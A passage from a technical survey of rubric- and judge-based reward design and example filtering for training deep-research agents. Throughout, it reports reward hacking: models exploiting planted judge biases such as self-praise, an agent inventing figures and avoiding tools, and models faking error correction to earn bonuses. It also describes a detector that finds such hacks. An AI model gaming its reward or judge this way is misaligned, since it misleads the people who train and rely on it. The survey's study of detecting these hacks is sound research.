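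The comparison may also have been too short to favour evolving criteria. At the main run's pace, 650 steps would cover each question only two or three times. The team expects the advantage to grow with longer training. This is plausible, but there is no model trained for 4,000 steps on fixed criteria to compare with the final model.

### Switching off the citation term

After 650 steps, the team switched off the citation term in the main run because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge slowed training badly. To check the decision, they continued training from that point to step 1,300 in two runs, one with the term and one without.

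| Benchmark | With citation term | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

The team concludes that the rubric, not the citation term, produces most of the gains. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because both runs had already trained with the citation term for 650 steps and no run trained without it from the start. The comparison therefore doesn't show what the term contributed during those 650 steps, when the agent may have learned most of its citation habits.

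Citation performance dropped after step 650, and the team switched the citation reward back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000. The 650-step comparison was too short to reveal this decline. A rubric score based only on the final text seems to preserve good citations for a while, but provides too little incentive for the agent to keep checking that its sources support what it writes. Scoring citations on a sample of steps, instead of every step, might have prevented the decline with less computation.

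### A smaller judge

Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with Qwen3-8B as the judge lowered the average from 59.6 to 58.3. The drop is modest for a judge no more capable than the model the team built the agent from, which was also Qwen3-8B.

A small judge can apply these rubrics partly because their criteria are specific. Judging whether a report is insightful requires knowledge of the field, while checking whether it names two particular benchmarks mainly requires careful reading. The team presents this as a way to improve a judge by giving it better information instead of more time to reason. The larger model does the difficult work once, when it uses web results to write a criterion that the small judge can then apply to every report.

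### The highest reward and far worse reports

Shao and colleagues compared a run that began with the cold start against one that began directly from Qwen3-8B. The run without the cold start reached a higher training reward and used many more tool calls, but its reports scored far worse on the benchmarks. This discrepancy remains unexplained.

One of DR Tulu's three conjectures is that the benchmarks measure different things from the training rubrics. HealthBench, for example, uses criteria written by experts, some of which are hard to guess from the question alone. But both runs had the same training questions, so this mismatch alone does not explain why one suffered more. It could if the cold start taught qualities that the benchmarks reward and the training rubrics ignore, because the run that skipped it would have had no other way to acquire them.

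Another conjecture is reward hacking. GPT-4.1-mini scored the reports during training, while most of the benchmarks use other judges, including GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models. An agent could learn to raise its GPT-4.1-mini scores without raising its scores from the other judges. ResearchQA offers a partial check because its judge is also GPT-4.1-mini. If the released agent had improved mainly by exploiting that judge, its gain should be largest there. It gained 7.2 points on ResearchQA, compared with 14.7 on HealthBench and 16.0 on ScholarQA-CS2, so judge-specific hacking does not seem to be the main source of its improvement. The run without the cold start could still have behaved differently. Scoring both runs' reports with several judges on the same criteria would help settle the question, but the team left further investigation to later work.

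The last conjecture is that if a weak starting model's reports are all poor, the judge may separate them by superficial features, and GRPO then reinforces whichever report scores highest. Evolving rubrics could make this worse because GPT-4.1 has to look for something that distinguishes the reports, and the clearest difference among uniformly bad ones may be trivial.

Rewards are also hard to compare between runs that use evolving rubrics. Each run earns part of its reward on criteria that GPT-4.1 derived from that run's own reports, so equal scores in two runs do not mean equal quality. The reward in the main run also jumped sharply around step 2,000, just after a restart, and the team does not explain why. One possible cause is that the restart emptied the store of added criteria, which would have made the rubrics easier. The score on the starting criteria alone, which the team tracks separately,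 is safer to compare because those criteria do not change.

Scores on short-answer tests, another independent measure, did not rise consistently with the report scores. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 75.5% after the cold start to 80.1% at step 1,000, but rl-research lists 75.9% for the final release, even though the reports kept improving. Scores on the other two short-answer tests barely changed after step 1,000, so the decline was not general. Some of the SimpleQA drop may reflect changes in live search results between the two evaluations.

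Within a single run, higher training reward usually went with better benchmark scores, so reward is useful for tracking progress. But if the team had used reward to choose between the two starting points, they would have dropped the cold start.

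## Rubric rewards for reports after DR Tulu

DR Tulu's criteria change while the agent trains. Most later report recipes fix theirs in advance, so the reward depends heavily on how the team wrote the criteria. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, trained a 32-billion-parameter agent this way (*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, 2025). *Mind DeepResearch Technical Report* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MindDR, a system built at the carmaker Li Auto with separate agents for planning, searching and writing. *DEEPRUBRIC* derives its questions and criteria from the same retrieved documents. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) send an agent to research each question before writing criteria for it. *How to Train a Finance Deep Research Agent*, an engineering account from the open-source agent project AgentScope, is unusually frank about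 what failed.

| Recipe | Source of the criteria | How the judge marks | Rest of the reward | Reported trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DeepResearch | Written before the question | Met or not met | Negative weights for faults | Judges disagreed on half marks |
| MindDR | DeepResearch Bench's template | 0 to 10, beside a reference report | Citation and format terms | Weaker search, more table errors |
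| *DEEPRUBRIC* | Tree of retrieved evidence | 0 to 4, with the evidence supplied | Format, citation and search terms | No gain after one pass through the data |
| Mei and colleagues | An agent's research on the question | Met or not met | Nothing | Collapse when the model kept writing its own criteria |
| AgentScope | Fixed qualities for all reports | Model extracts claims, rules score them | Penalty for almost no tool calls | Thorough-looking reports on unreliable data |

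### Writing the criteria before the question

DR Tulu starts from a user's question and infers what a good report should contain, whereas StepFun writes the criteria first and the question afterwards. A strong language model writes a hidden summary of a task together with weighted criteria, and labels each criterion as an explicit requirement, an implicit requirement or a fault. It then writes the user's question from the criteria and labels them again. If any label has changed, StepFun discards the example. A label might change, for instance, if a criterion about costs started as an explicit requirement but the finished question never mentioned costs.

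*DEEPRUBRIC* also works backwards, but it starts from documents. A model takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, splits it into narrower questions and retrieves passages for each. Three levels of splitting produce a tree with about 54 nodes on average. The model then picks around five of the narrowest questions, merges them into one research question and writes about seven criteria. About 58% of the criteria require particular facts and come with the supporting passages. The others require reasoning, such as a comparison.

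The questions and their criteria were often poorly aligned despite their common origin. When GPT-5.1 checked the 9,838 generated pairs, it revised 91.5%, dropped 7.9% and left 0.6% unchanged. A mismatch between the question and its criteria was the main reason for more than half of the revisions.

Mei and colleagues keep the original question. Their agent searches up to ten times for facts that a good answer needs and mistakes that models tend to make. A model then turns the findings into yes-or-no criteria of equal weight. When GPT-5 writes the criteria, about 27% of them name something the answer should not do or claim.

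MindDR's criteria follow RACE, the scheme that DeepResearch Bench uses to score reports on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. Li Auto's team had a strong model write criteria for its training questions, using the benchmark's own template. In one printed example, which asks how the Chinese model DeepSeek triggered educational reform, insight counts for 44% of the score and comprehensiveness for 29%. A typical criterion is whether the report lists concrete uses, such as tutoring and assessment. None of the four qualities is accuracy, so a report could satisfy that criterion with invented uses.

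### Half marks and supporting evidence

*DEEPRUBRIC* uses a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters as its judge. Unlike DR Tulu's judge, this judge receives the supporting passages for each factual criterion, so it can compare a date or a finding with the source.

StepFun first scored each criterion 1, 0.5 or 0, as in DR Tulu. It found that strong judge models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about which criteria a report had partially satisfied. It therefore dropped the half marks, so a partly met requirement now scores 0 and a partly committed fault counts in full.

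The new scheme changes which reports training favours. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted requirements. Under the old scheme, a report that half-meets both would have scored 0.5, the same as a report that fully meets one and ignores the other. Under the new scheme, the first report scores 0 and the second still scores 0.5. The marks are more consistent, but an agent earns nothing for improving from ignoring a requirement to half-meeting it.

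StepFun also trained its own smaller judge on a stronger model's scores and explanations, because having a large model check dozens of criteria per report would have been too slow and expensive. StepFun observed that good criteria often matter more than a strong judge. Shao and colleagues concluded much the same when they replaced GPT-4.1-mini with an 8-billion-parameter model.

AgentScope gives its judge even less discretion. For factuality and citations, a language model only extracts claims, sources and the links between them, and fixed rules compute the score. If a report cites a company's annual report for a fall in gross margin from 18% to 12%, the model records whether the figure is explicit, whether a source is cited and whether the conclusion matches the data. When a score looks wrong, an engineer can trace it to the extraction or the rule.

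If the scoring program fails, AgentScope gives the report a 0 so that training can continue, but this could penalize the report for a technical fault. In a group of four reports that all deserve 0.7, one such failure gives the affected report a GRPO advantage of −1.73 and the other three +0.58. Leaving the affected report out of the group would avoid the penalty.

### When the benchmark score became the reward

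AgentScope first built a benchmark of 30 finance questions that scores how well a report organizes evidence and reasons from it, then used that score as the training reward. The score had been useful for comparing finished reports, but it was easy to exploit in training. The agent learned to produce analysis built on unreliable data, and reports with a formal structure but little depth.

The team kept the analysis score as the largest part of the reward and added terms for factuality, traceable citations and presentation. They also penalized rollouts with almost no tool calls. In early runs with unstable data services, models had avoided tools and invented figures.

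During training with the new reward, the analysis score rose from about 0.30 to over 0.60 and factuality from about 0.60 to 0.73, while presentation stayed above 0.95. The agent scored 47.6 on DeepResearch Bench, up from 12.7 for the model it started from. It did about as well on other subjects as on finance. AgentScope does not compare the old and new rewards on that benchmark, so the contribution of the added terms is unknown.

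The other recipes add similar terms. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives the rubric a weight of 0.5, format 0.2, citations 0.2 and searching 0.1. Once every report gets full marks for format and searching, only the rubric and citations separate the reports' scores, in a ratio of 5 to 2. Part of the citation term favours reports with at least six distinct citations spread evenly through the text. This part is worth at most 0.024 of the total reward, so it should matter only when reports are otherwise nearly tied.

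MindDR's citation term has a sharper cutoff. It compares the number of citations with the number in a reference report written by a strong model. If the reference has 20, a report with 14 relevant citations gets +0.1, while one with 13 gets −1, however good those citations are. A citation counts as valid if its description is textually close enough to the cited passage, which again favours staying near the source's wording. The format term subtracts 1 each for missing answer markers, badly formed lists or tables, and badly formed citations. MindDR scales both terms according to how often a given base model makes these errors.

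### Fewer rollouts for the same score

The main claim of *DEEPRUBRIC* is training efficiency. Its 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 68.3 on ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench after 140 training steps, compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu after 1,900. It used 71,680 rollouts to DR Tulu's 486,400, and 750 GPU-hours to about 9,700. The difference in GPU-hours overstates how much the criteria contributed, because the agent searched a local document collection instead of waiting for web services. Search speed does not affect the rollout counts, but the two projects also used different questions, judges and cold starts.

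A better test keeps the training questions fixed and changes only how the criteria came about. Each run lasted 75 steps.

| Criteria | Average of three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, revised by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67.0 |
| Evidence tree, not revised | 65.6 |
| Written from the question alone | 64.8 |
| Written from the question after a search | 63.3 |

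Revised tree criteria beat criteria written from the question alone by 2.3 points, of which the tree accounts for 0.8 and the revision for 1.5. The paper's conclusion that the tree provides most of the signal therefore doesn't hold for this comparison. It does hold against search-based criteria, which the tree criteria beat by 2.3 points even before revision.

The bottom two rows also reverse the result of Shao and colleagues, who found that searching first gave better criteria than relying on memory. This may be because a question merged from five separate leaves covers several subjects, so one search using the whole question may return passages about only some of them. The reversal could also be due to chance, since each row is a single run.

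*DEEPRUBRIC* also tests the criteria without training anything. The team took 750 of the agent's reports and changed three to five facts, such as a name or a year, in a copy of each. The tree criteria ranked the original above the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs, against 86.8% for search-based criteria. The test somewhat favours the tree criteria, because the agent that wrote the reports was trained on them and had presumably learned to include the facts they check.

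More training on the same 9,000 questions did not help, and the average slipped from 68.3 to 68.1 after about two passes. With 18,000 questions and the same number of steps, it reached 69.4, so the smaller question set had been limiting the score. In a blinded comparison, human evaluators preferred the agent's report on 12 of 30 questions and DR Tulu's on 8, with 10 ties, which suggests that the agent is at least as good as DR Tulu.

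StepFun's main result is a score of 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 tasks with 20 to 43 expert-written criteria each. The score reflects far more than the reward, because StepFun trained the model on at least 150 billion tokens of material about planning, searching, checking and writing before any reinforcement learning.

Scores from different papers are not comparable. For example, AgentScope reports a DeepResearch Bench score of 27.7 for Tongyi DeepResearch, while *DEEPRUBRIC* reports 40.6 and Mei and colleagues, who replaced live search with a fixed set of documents, report 41.9.

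### Training on the test's own criteria

MindDR scored 52.5 on DeepResearch Bench, the highest result reported for any of these agents. Its training criteria came from the same template as the benchmark's criteria, though for different questions. Li Auto's own benchmark is even closer to the training material. It uses RACE too, and its 500 questions come from the company's user logs, which also supplied some of the training questions.

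A higher score could mean that the agent now writes better reports by any reasonable standard, or that it has learned what this template tends to reward. Measures that don't depend on the template help distinguish these explanations. The next table shows results for two models that Li Auto's team trained on the report reward. RACE scores are from the company's benchmark, and BrowseComp-ZH tests search. DAPO and GSPO are variants of GRPO.

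| Model and training | RACE | Table errors | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30B, before report training | 39.5 | 0.41% | 47.1% |
| 30B, GRPO | 41.7 | 0.85% | 29.1% |
| 30B, DAPO | 43.3 | 0.65% | 43.3% |
| 30B, GSPO | 44.1 | 0.50% | 45.7% |
| 32B, before report training | 43.3 | 0.41% | 35.7% |
| 32B, GRPO | 48.1 | 2.60% | 28.6% |
| 32B, DAPO | 48.8 | 2.70% | 35.6% |

RACE rose in every run, while table errors increased and search got worse or stayed level. The loss of search skill depended mostly on the algorithm, since the 30-billion-parameter model lost 18 points with GRPO and only 1.4 with GSPO. Table errors rose even though the format term penalized badly formed tables. Reports with more tables would have more chances to contain an error, but the team does not say how many tables there were. These runs compare algorithms under one reward, so they do not show what the citation and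 format terms contributed.

Another experiment raises more doubt about what RACE measures. Li Auto's team added training examples that contained a question and its criteria but no retrieved material, so the model had to write from memory. The 32-billion-parameter model's RACE score rose from 48.8 to 50.6, and its insight score from 47.7 to 51.0. Such practice may well improve writing, which is the writer agent's job, but the result also means a model can gain on RACE without getting better at using evidence.

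The team repaired some remaining faults by training the model further on pairs of good and bad outputs from its own reports. This cut table errors from 2.70% to 1.22% and errors of tense, such as predicting something for a year that had already passed, from 6.2% to 2.0%. The RACE score barely moved, from 50.06 to 50.07, so the reward had barely detected these faults.

Mei and colleagues test shared criteria more directly. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, changing only who wrote the criteria. ResearchQA supplied 300 of the questions, and one run used ResearchQA's own criteria as the reward.

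| Who wrote the criteria | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| The source datasets | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 |
| The model itself, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 |
| The model itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 |

The run trained with ResearchQA's own criteria gained 3.3 points on ResearchQA, slightly less than the 3.8 gained with GPT-5's criteria. If sharing criteria with the test inflated scores, the first run should have had an advantage. This suggests that shared criteria matter less than one might fear, though every run trained on ResearchQA questions, which may have raised all the scores. No run used GPT-5 criteria written without the research step, so the comparison doesn't test the paper's central idea.

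As with DR Tulu, the citation term in the *DEEPRUBRIC* reward overlaps with ScholarQA-CS2's scoring. The agent gained 6.5 points on that benchmark from the cold start to the final model, 4.6 of them from citation precision and recall. Its gains of 10.4 points on ResearchQA and 5.6 on DeepResearch Bench are better evidence that the content of its reports improved.

### When the model writes its own criteria

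In the last two rows of the previous table, the model being trained also researched and wrote the criteria. After each round of training, the improved model wrote new criteria for the next round. This removes the cost of calling GPT-5. Three rounds were safe for the 8-billion-parameter model. Mei and colleagues then deliberately ran five rounds with a 30-billion-parameter model. Its average on three research and search tests fell from 51.3 after two rounds to 22.7 after four, and training failed completely in the fifth.

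They attribute the collapse to compounding errors, in which a model that has learned to exploit slightly bad criteria writes worse ones for its successor. The warning sign was the share of rewards that were either 0 or at least 0.99. It fell from 9.6% in the first round to 5.4% in the second, then rose to 19.5% in the third, when the test average was still 51.1. Extreme scores also make tied groups more likely.

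The team proposes stopping when this share *P<sub>n</sub>* in round *n* satisfies

$$P_n > \max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1})$$

In the third round the limit was 15%, because twice 5.4% is only 10.8%, so the rule would have stopped training one round before the collapse. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern. Two models are weak evidence for a fixed threshold, but the measure needs only the rewards that training already produces.

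### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows a report's true quality, so it is hard to tell when hacking begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the fault themselves. One judge scored each answer against its rubric. Another looked for an irrelevant feature and added 0.5 to the reward if it found one:

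$$R = R_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here *b* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a particular layout. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on this reward and tracked the clean score separately.

One dataset tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other contains health questions. The model did not search or write cited reports, so the results apply to rubric rewards in general and only indirectly to research agents.

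Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. Wang and colleagues date its start to the step where the full reward has diverged from the clean one and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, and a value above 1 means it was more common in good ones.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Best detector's estimate |
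|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

On each dataset, the model found a hack sooner when the feature correlated more strongly with good answers, probably because ordinary training reinforces such a feature before the bonus has much effect. If this carries over to research reports, the features to watch are those good reports already have, such as dense citation and frequent tables.

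How fast a hack spread after that depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. The layout hack spread most slowly. When simply asked to use the special layout, the model succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Training on the clean reward raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

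To detect the hacks, the team gave an AI agent the training logs, with the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards but no information about the planted feature. The agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the step where its use rose sharply. The best version of the agent found all six hacks and was off by 120 steps in total, 82 of them on the gradual layout hack. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found all six, with total errors of 269 steps on Claude Sonnet and 274 on Claude Opus. Simpler monitors that read the model's reasoning one step at a time missed three of the six. All six runs contained a hack, so these results do not measure false alarms.

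### Fixed or evolving criteria

The results of *DEEPRUBRIC* make a good case for fixed criteria. Its agent matched DR Tulu with about a seventh of the rollouts, and the direct comparison by Shao and colleagues found a benefit of at most two points from letting criteria evolve. A team can also check fixed criteria before training, and scores from different stages of a run remain comparable. Rewriting criteria during training risks a collapse like the one Mei and colleagues reported. DR Tulu is less exposed to this risk because GPT-4.1, which does not change during training, writes the new criteria.

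The argument for evolving criteria is that a fixed rubric cannot penalize hacks its author did not foresee. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, half of the hacks began after step 300. *DEEPRUBRIC* is especially vulnerable to such hacks because its weights cannot be negative and its checking stage removed the criteria that penalized faults. Its 140-step run may have been too short for slow hacks to appear, though steps in different studies involve different amounts of training.

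Fixed criteria also distinguish less between reports as the agent learns to meet them. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) shows why this matters with a one-billion-parameter model that earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The model used the word in half its answers after 77 steps when the stated task was moderately hard and its performance was still improving, after 47 when the task was so easy that it already had full marks, and after 38 when the task was nearly impossible. In the last two cases, the model had little left to learn from the stated task, so the bonus competed with a weaker training signal. DR Tulu drops added criteria that no longer separate the reports and writes new ones, which should help maintain a signal that competes with such unintended rewards.

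The two approaches can be combined. A team could start with checked, fixed criteria and add a negative one only when someone reading the logs, or a detector like the one Wang and colleagues built, finds a new unwanted behavior. Unlike in DR Tulu, that criterion could then stay for the rest of the run, in case the behavior returns.

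## Reward checks used to filter training examples

Training recipes often also use their reward checks earlier, to filter examples for the cold start, the fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. A stronger model, the teacher, attempts the tasks, and the new agent learns to imitate the attempts that pass. Fine-tuning makes every thought and tool call in those attempts more likely, whatever the reason they passed, so a flaw in a check can shape the agent before it receives any reward.

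### Filtering once or rewarding throughout

A filter runs once over existing text, so the share of wrong examples in the training set stays the same however long fine-tuning lasts. Suppose a teacher produces 600 trajectories with right answers and 400 with wrong ones, and a judge accepts all the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The training set then has 620 examples, of which 20, or about 3%, are wrong.

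When the same judge is used as a reward, its error rate can grow because training makes tricks that fool it more common. If one of sixteen rollouts on a question fools the judge and the other fifteen fail, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would give a real success.

Repeated sampling increases the chance that a wrong attempt will pass the filter. WebDancer (Wu et al.) allows up to five attempts per question. If each wrong attempt independently has a 5% chance of passing, a question the teacher cannot solve has a 23% chance of contributing a wrong example. Bad examples therefore tend to come from the hardest questions.

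Rejecting good work does less harm in a filter than in a reward. If a filter rejects a valid alternative answer to one of WebSailor's vague questions, only one training example is lost, but a reward that rejects the same answer can penalize the whole rollout, including its good searches. A filter can be strict if the teacher produces plenty of trajectories, but strictness also changes what kind of trajectory remains.

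### What each filter keeps

Most of the filters require a correct answer where a stored one exists, but their other requirements differ. The table includes the search specialist from *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Recipe | Answer check | Other checks | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDancer | GPT-4o as judge | Format, repetition, judged quality | 7,678 with short reasoning, 6,550 with long |
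| WebSailor | Correct answer | At most 32,000 tokens, more than five tool calls | Just over 2,000 |
| DR Tulu, short answers | F1 above 0.9 or a judge's match | Format | About 5,800 |
| DR Tulu, reports | None | Format | About 10,250 |
| KAT-Coder-V2 | Correct answer | No failed tool calls or duplicate queries | Not given |

WebLeaper also sets minimum levels of entity coverage and efficiency, the measures described earlier.

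WebDancer's examples came from about 100,000 synthetic questions. After the format and correctness checks, a rule limited any ten-token sequence to four occurrences in a trajectory. A language model then checked that trajectories were free of redundant information, relevant to the goal and soundly reasoned. Models trained on the long-reasoning examples still produced the looping outputs described earlier, even though the teacher's text had been filtered.

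WebDancer's rule on the number of actions is also unclear. The paper describes filtering out trajectories with more than two actions, but the short-reasoning examples average 4.56 actions. Li and colleagues found that more than half of WebDancer's trajectories had just two tool calls, so the rule probably removes only those with fewer than two.

Wu and colleagues trained the reasoning model QwQ-32B separately on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered data gave better results on GAIA when examples were scarce. They tested all the filters together, so the comparison does not show whether correctness, repetition or judged quality made the difference. The correctness filter used GPT-4o as its judge, while the later reward used a Qwen model, which makes training less likely to reinforce the same mistakes twice.

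WebSailor's reward has no term for searching, but its filter has a somewhat similar effect because it keeps only examples with more than five tool calls, which removes every example of a quick answer. Li and colleagues report that the finished agent often makes several calls even on simple questions, though they think many of these are useful cross-checks. The cold-started model made a high, steady number of calls throughout reinforcement learning. A model trained without the cold start increased its calls but stayed well below that level.

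The 32,000-token limit has the opposite effect. Li and colleagues set it because the teacher could handle longer contexts than the model they were training. They acknowledge that it may cap the agent's ability on harder problems, since many of the agent's failures came from exceeding the context limit.

### Thoughts written with hindsight

WebSailor's filters also do not check the thoughts that the agent imitates. WebSailor discards the teacher's wordy reasoning and keeps its actions and search results. Another model then writes a short thought to justify each action. The thought is supposed to come before the action, but the model writing it sees both the action and its result. It could therefore write "the composer was probably trained in Cali" because the next search result says so. An agent that imitates such thoughts might learn to guess with unjustified confidence. The correct-answer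 check cannot detect these thoughts because they don't change the actions or the answer.

DR Tulu has a similar problem in 1,000 examples that Shao and colleagues converted into series of searches from Ai2 ScholarQA, a system that collects all its sources before writing. GPT-4.1 read each finished section and the papers it cited, then wrote a query that could have led to those papers. Because each query was based on an existing answer, these examples cannot teach an agent what to do after a query that finds nothing useful.

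The rest of DR Tulu's examples came mainly from GPT-5. For short answers, the F1 threshold of 0.9 is strict enough to avoid most of the problems that F1 causes as a reward. An answer that adds one word to the reference passes only if the reference has at least five words, and the nearly right date that scored 0.67 in Wan and colleagues' experiments would fail. The judge can then accept correct answers that failed the F1 check because they use different words.

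For reports, which make up almost two-thirds of the examples, Shao and colleagues describe only a format check on the teacher's output. They filtered the questions more strictly, using GPT-5 to score each one on whether it needed searching, planning and synthesis, and kept about 20% of those from OpenScholar and 10% of those from a collection of chatbot queries. Filtering the questions does not ensure that the reports are good, however. The GPT-5 report with the copied 40-word sentence passed the format check, and a citation filter would not have caught the copying either.

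### DR Tulu's own reports as examples

Shao and colleagues also tried a filter much closer to their reward. The fine-tuned model wrote two to four new trajectories for each prompt in a random sample of its training prompts. The team applied the earlier checks, then kept a long report only if its rubric coverage and citation precision both exceeded 0.6. Further training on the trajectories that passed improved the fine-tuned model. After reinforcement learning, however, the version without this extra training performed better, so the team used it for the final run.

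Reduced variety may explain the lower final score. Training a model on its own accepted reports makes it repeat approaches it already uses, and GRPO can reinforce only approaches that still appear in the model's outputs. The model may also have learned from the filtered examples some of what it would otherwise have learned from the reward, but that would explain a smaller gain from reinforcement learning, not a lower final score.

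The threshold also gives all accepted reports the same weight in fine-tuning, so a report that scores 0.61 on both measures counts as much as one that scores 0.95. It excludes a report with excellent coverage but a citation score of 0.59. A reward would assign a different value to each of these three reports.

*WebCoT* (2025) uses the model being trained, Llama-3.3-70B, to judge whether its own attempts succeeded. If the model marks a failed attempt as a success, the attempt stays in the training data and fine-tuning reinforces the mistake. *WebCoT* limits the damage by doing only one round, whereas Mei and colleagues ran repeated rounds with self-written criteria, which ended in collapse.

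### Correct answers or useful behaviour

DR Tulu's experiment suggests that the best fine-tuned model is not always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them* (Jin, Paladugu and Xiong, 2025) tested this more directly by examining whether training examples need correct answers.

They took 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. Language models compared the two attempts at each question and extracted what the successful ones did differently. Four behaviours emerged:

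- checking information across sources
- weighing the authority of sources that conflict
- changing the search strategy in response to results
- noticing and correcting earlier mistakes

Gemini then made ten attempts at each question in a larger set, and a language model checked every trajectory for the four behaviours. Jin and colleagues built several training sets of about 20,000 steps each from these trajectories. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on each set, then ran GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The scores below are averages over GAIA, WebWalkerQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

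| Fine-tuning examples | Correct answers | Steps per trajectory | Score before GRPO | Score after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Random | 40% | 4.6 | 12.5 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers | 100% | 3.9 | 12.6 | 20.0 |
| All four behaviours | 50% | 6.8 | 11.8 | 22.1 |
| All four, correct answers only | 100% | 5.9 | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four, wrong answers only | 0% | 7.6 | 9.2 | 23.5 |

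Among examples with all four behaviours, the model trained on wrong answers scored 2.1 points lower than the model trained on correct ones before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the gap was 0.1 points. The right-or-wrong reward apparently taught the model to finish its searches correctly, even when its training examples ended in wrong answers.

A correctness filter can also remove useful behaviour. Error correction appeared in 36.2% of the random trajectories but only 28.0% of those selected for correct answers, which were also shorter. Both differences probably arise because the filter keeps more easy questions, which a teacher answers correctly more often and with fewer mistakes to correct.

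Some of the benefit may come from learning to keep searching rather than from the four behaviours. The examples with all four behaviours had many more steps than the others, and the ones with wrong answers had the most. Jin and colleagues matched the total number of steps between sets but not the length of each trajectory, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of persistence from that of the behaviours.

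Some of the differences between runs may also be noise. The mixed set of right and wrong answers scored about 1.5 points below both the all-right and all-wrong sets, a pattern that correctness cannot explain. The mixed set's 2.1-point lead over ordinary correct-answer filtering is only slightly larger, so it may also be noise.

Results from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model give some support. The model scored 19.9 after training on the four behaviours and 17.4 after training on correct answers. The paper's table gives the second score as 13.3, but that does not match the average of the three scores it lists.

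The model fine-tuned on the four behaviours kept trying a wider range of actions for longer, which gave GRPO more to select from. Familiarity with the format does not explain the benefit, because the Qwen model without any fine-tuning learned to produce valid actions within 20 steps of reinforcement learning and was more consistent than the fine-tuned model after that.

Other filters remove some of the behaviour that Jin and colleagues found useful. KAT-Coder-V2 excludes any trajectory with a failed tool call, even if the agent recovered. *WebClipper* (2026) prunes loops and dead ends from trajectories to leave the shortest path to the answer. That may suit *WebClipper*'s goal of making already capable agents more efficient, but a weaker agent could miss the chance to learn how to get out of a dead end.

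### The same behaviours as a reward

Jin and colleagues also rewarded the four behaviours directly. Starting from the original Qwen model, they added 0.1 to the outcome reward for each kind of behaviour in a rollout:

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.1N$$

Checking across sources rose from 28.3% of trajectories to 67.3%, and error correction rose from 39.7% to 86.5%. But the model scored only 7.8 on GAIA, while ordinary reinforcement learning scored 16.3 in the same table and 11.7 in the paper's main results. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to imitate these behaviours superficially. A model can earn credit for error correction by announcing a trivial error and fixing it.

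When every answer in a group is wrong, standard GRPO can train on this bonus at full strength, as it can with WebDancer's format term. A small model fails many questions, so much of its training may have rewarded only the display of good habits. The behaviour check had earlier been used as a filter to select examples from Gemini, which was not rewarded for displaying those habits.

### Judge scores as preferences

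Researchers can also use judge scores to train a model on pairs of good and bad answers. In *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering*, Yamada, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) used this approach for a winning system in the text-to-text track of MMU-RAG, a NeurIPS 2025 competition.

Their untuned agent, built on an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered each of 1,000 questions twenty times. OpenAI's o3-mini scored the answers for clarity and insight. For the 500 questions with web pages that users had clicked on, it also scored factuality against key points from those pages. For each question, the team paired the highest-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring answer, as the rejected one, and broke ties in favor of the answer that used more searches. They dropped answers with formatting errors and pairs whose scores differed by less than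 0.3, which left 983 pairs.

They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

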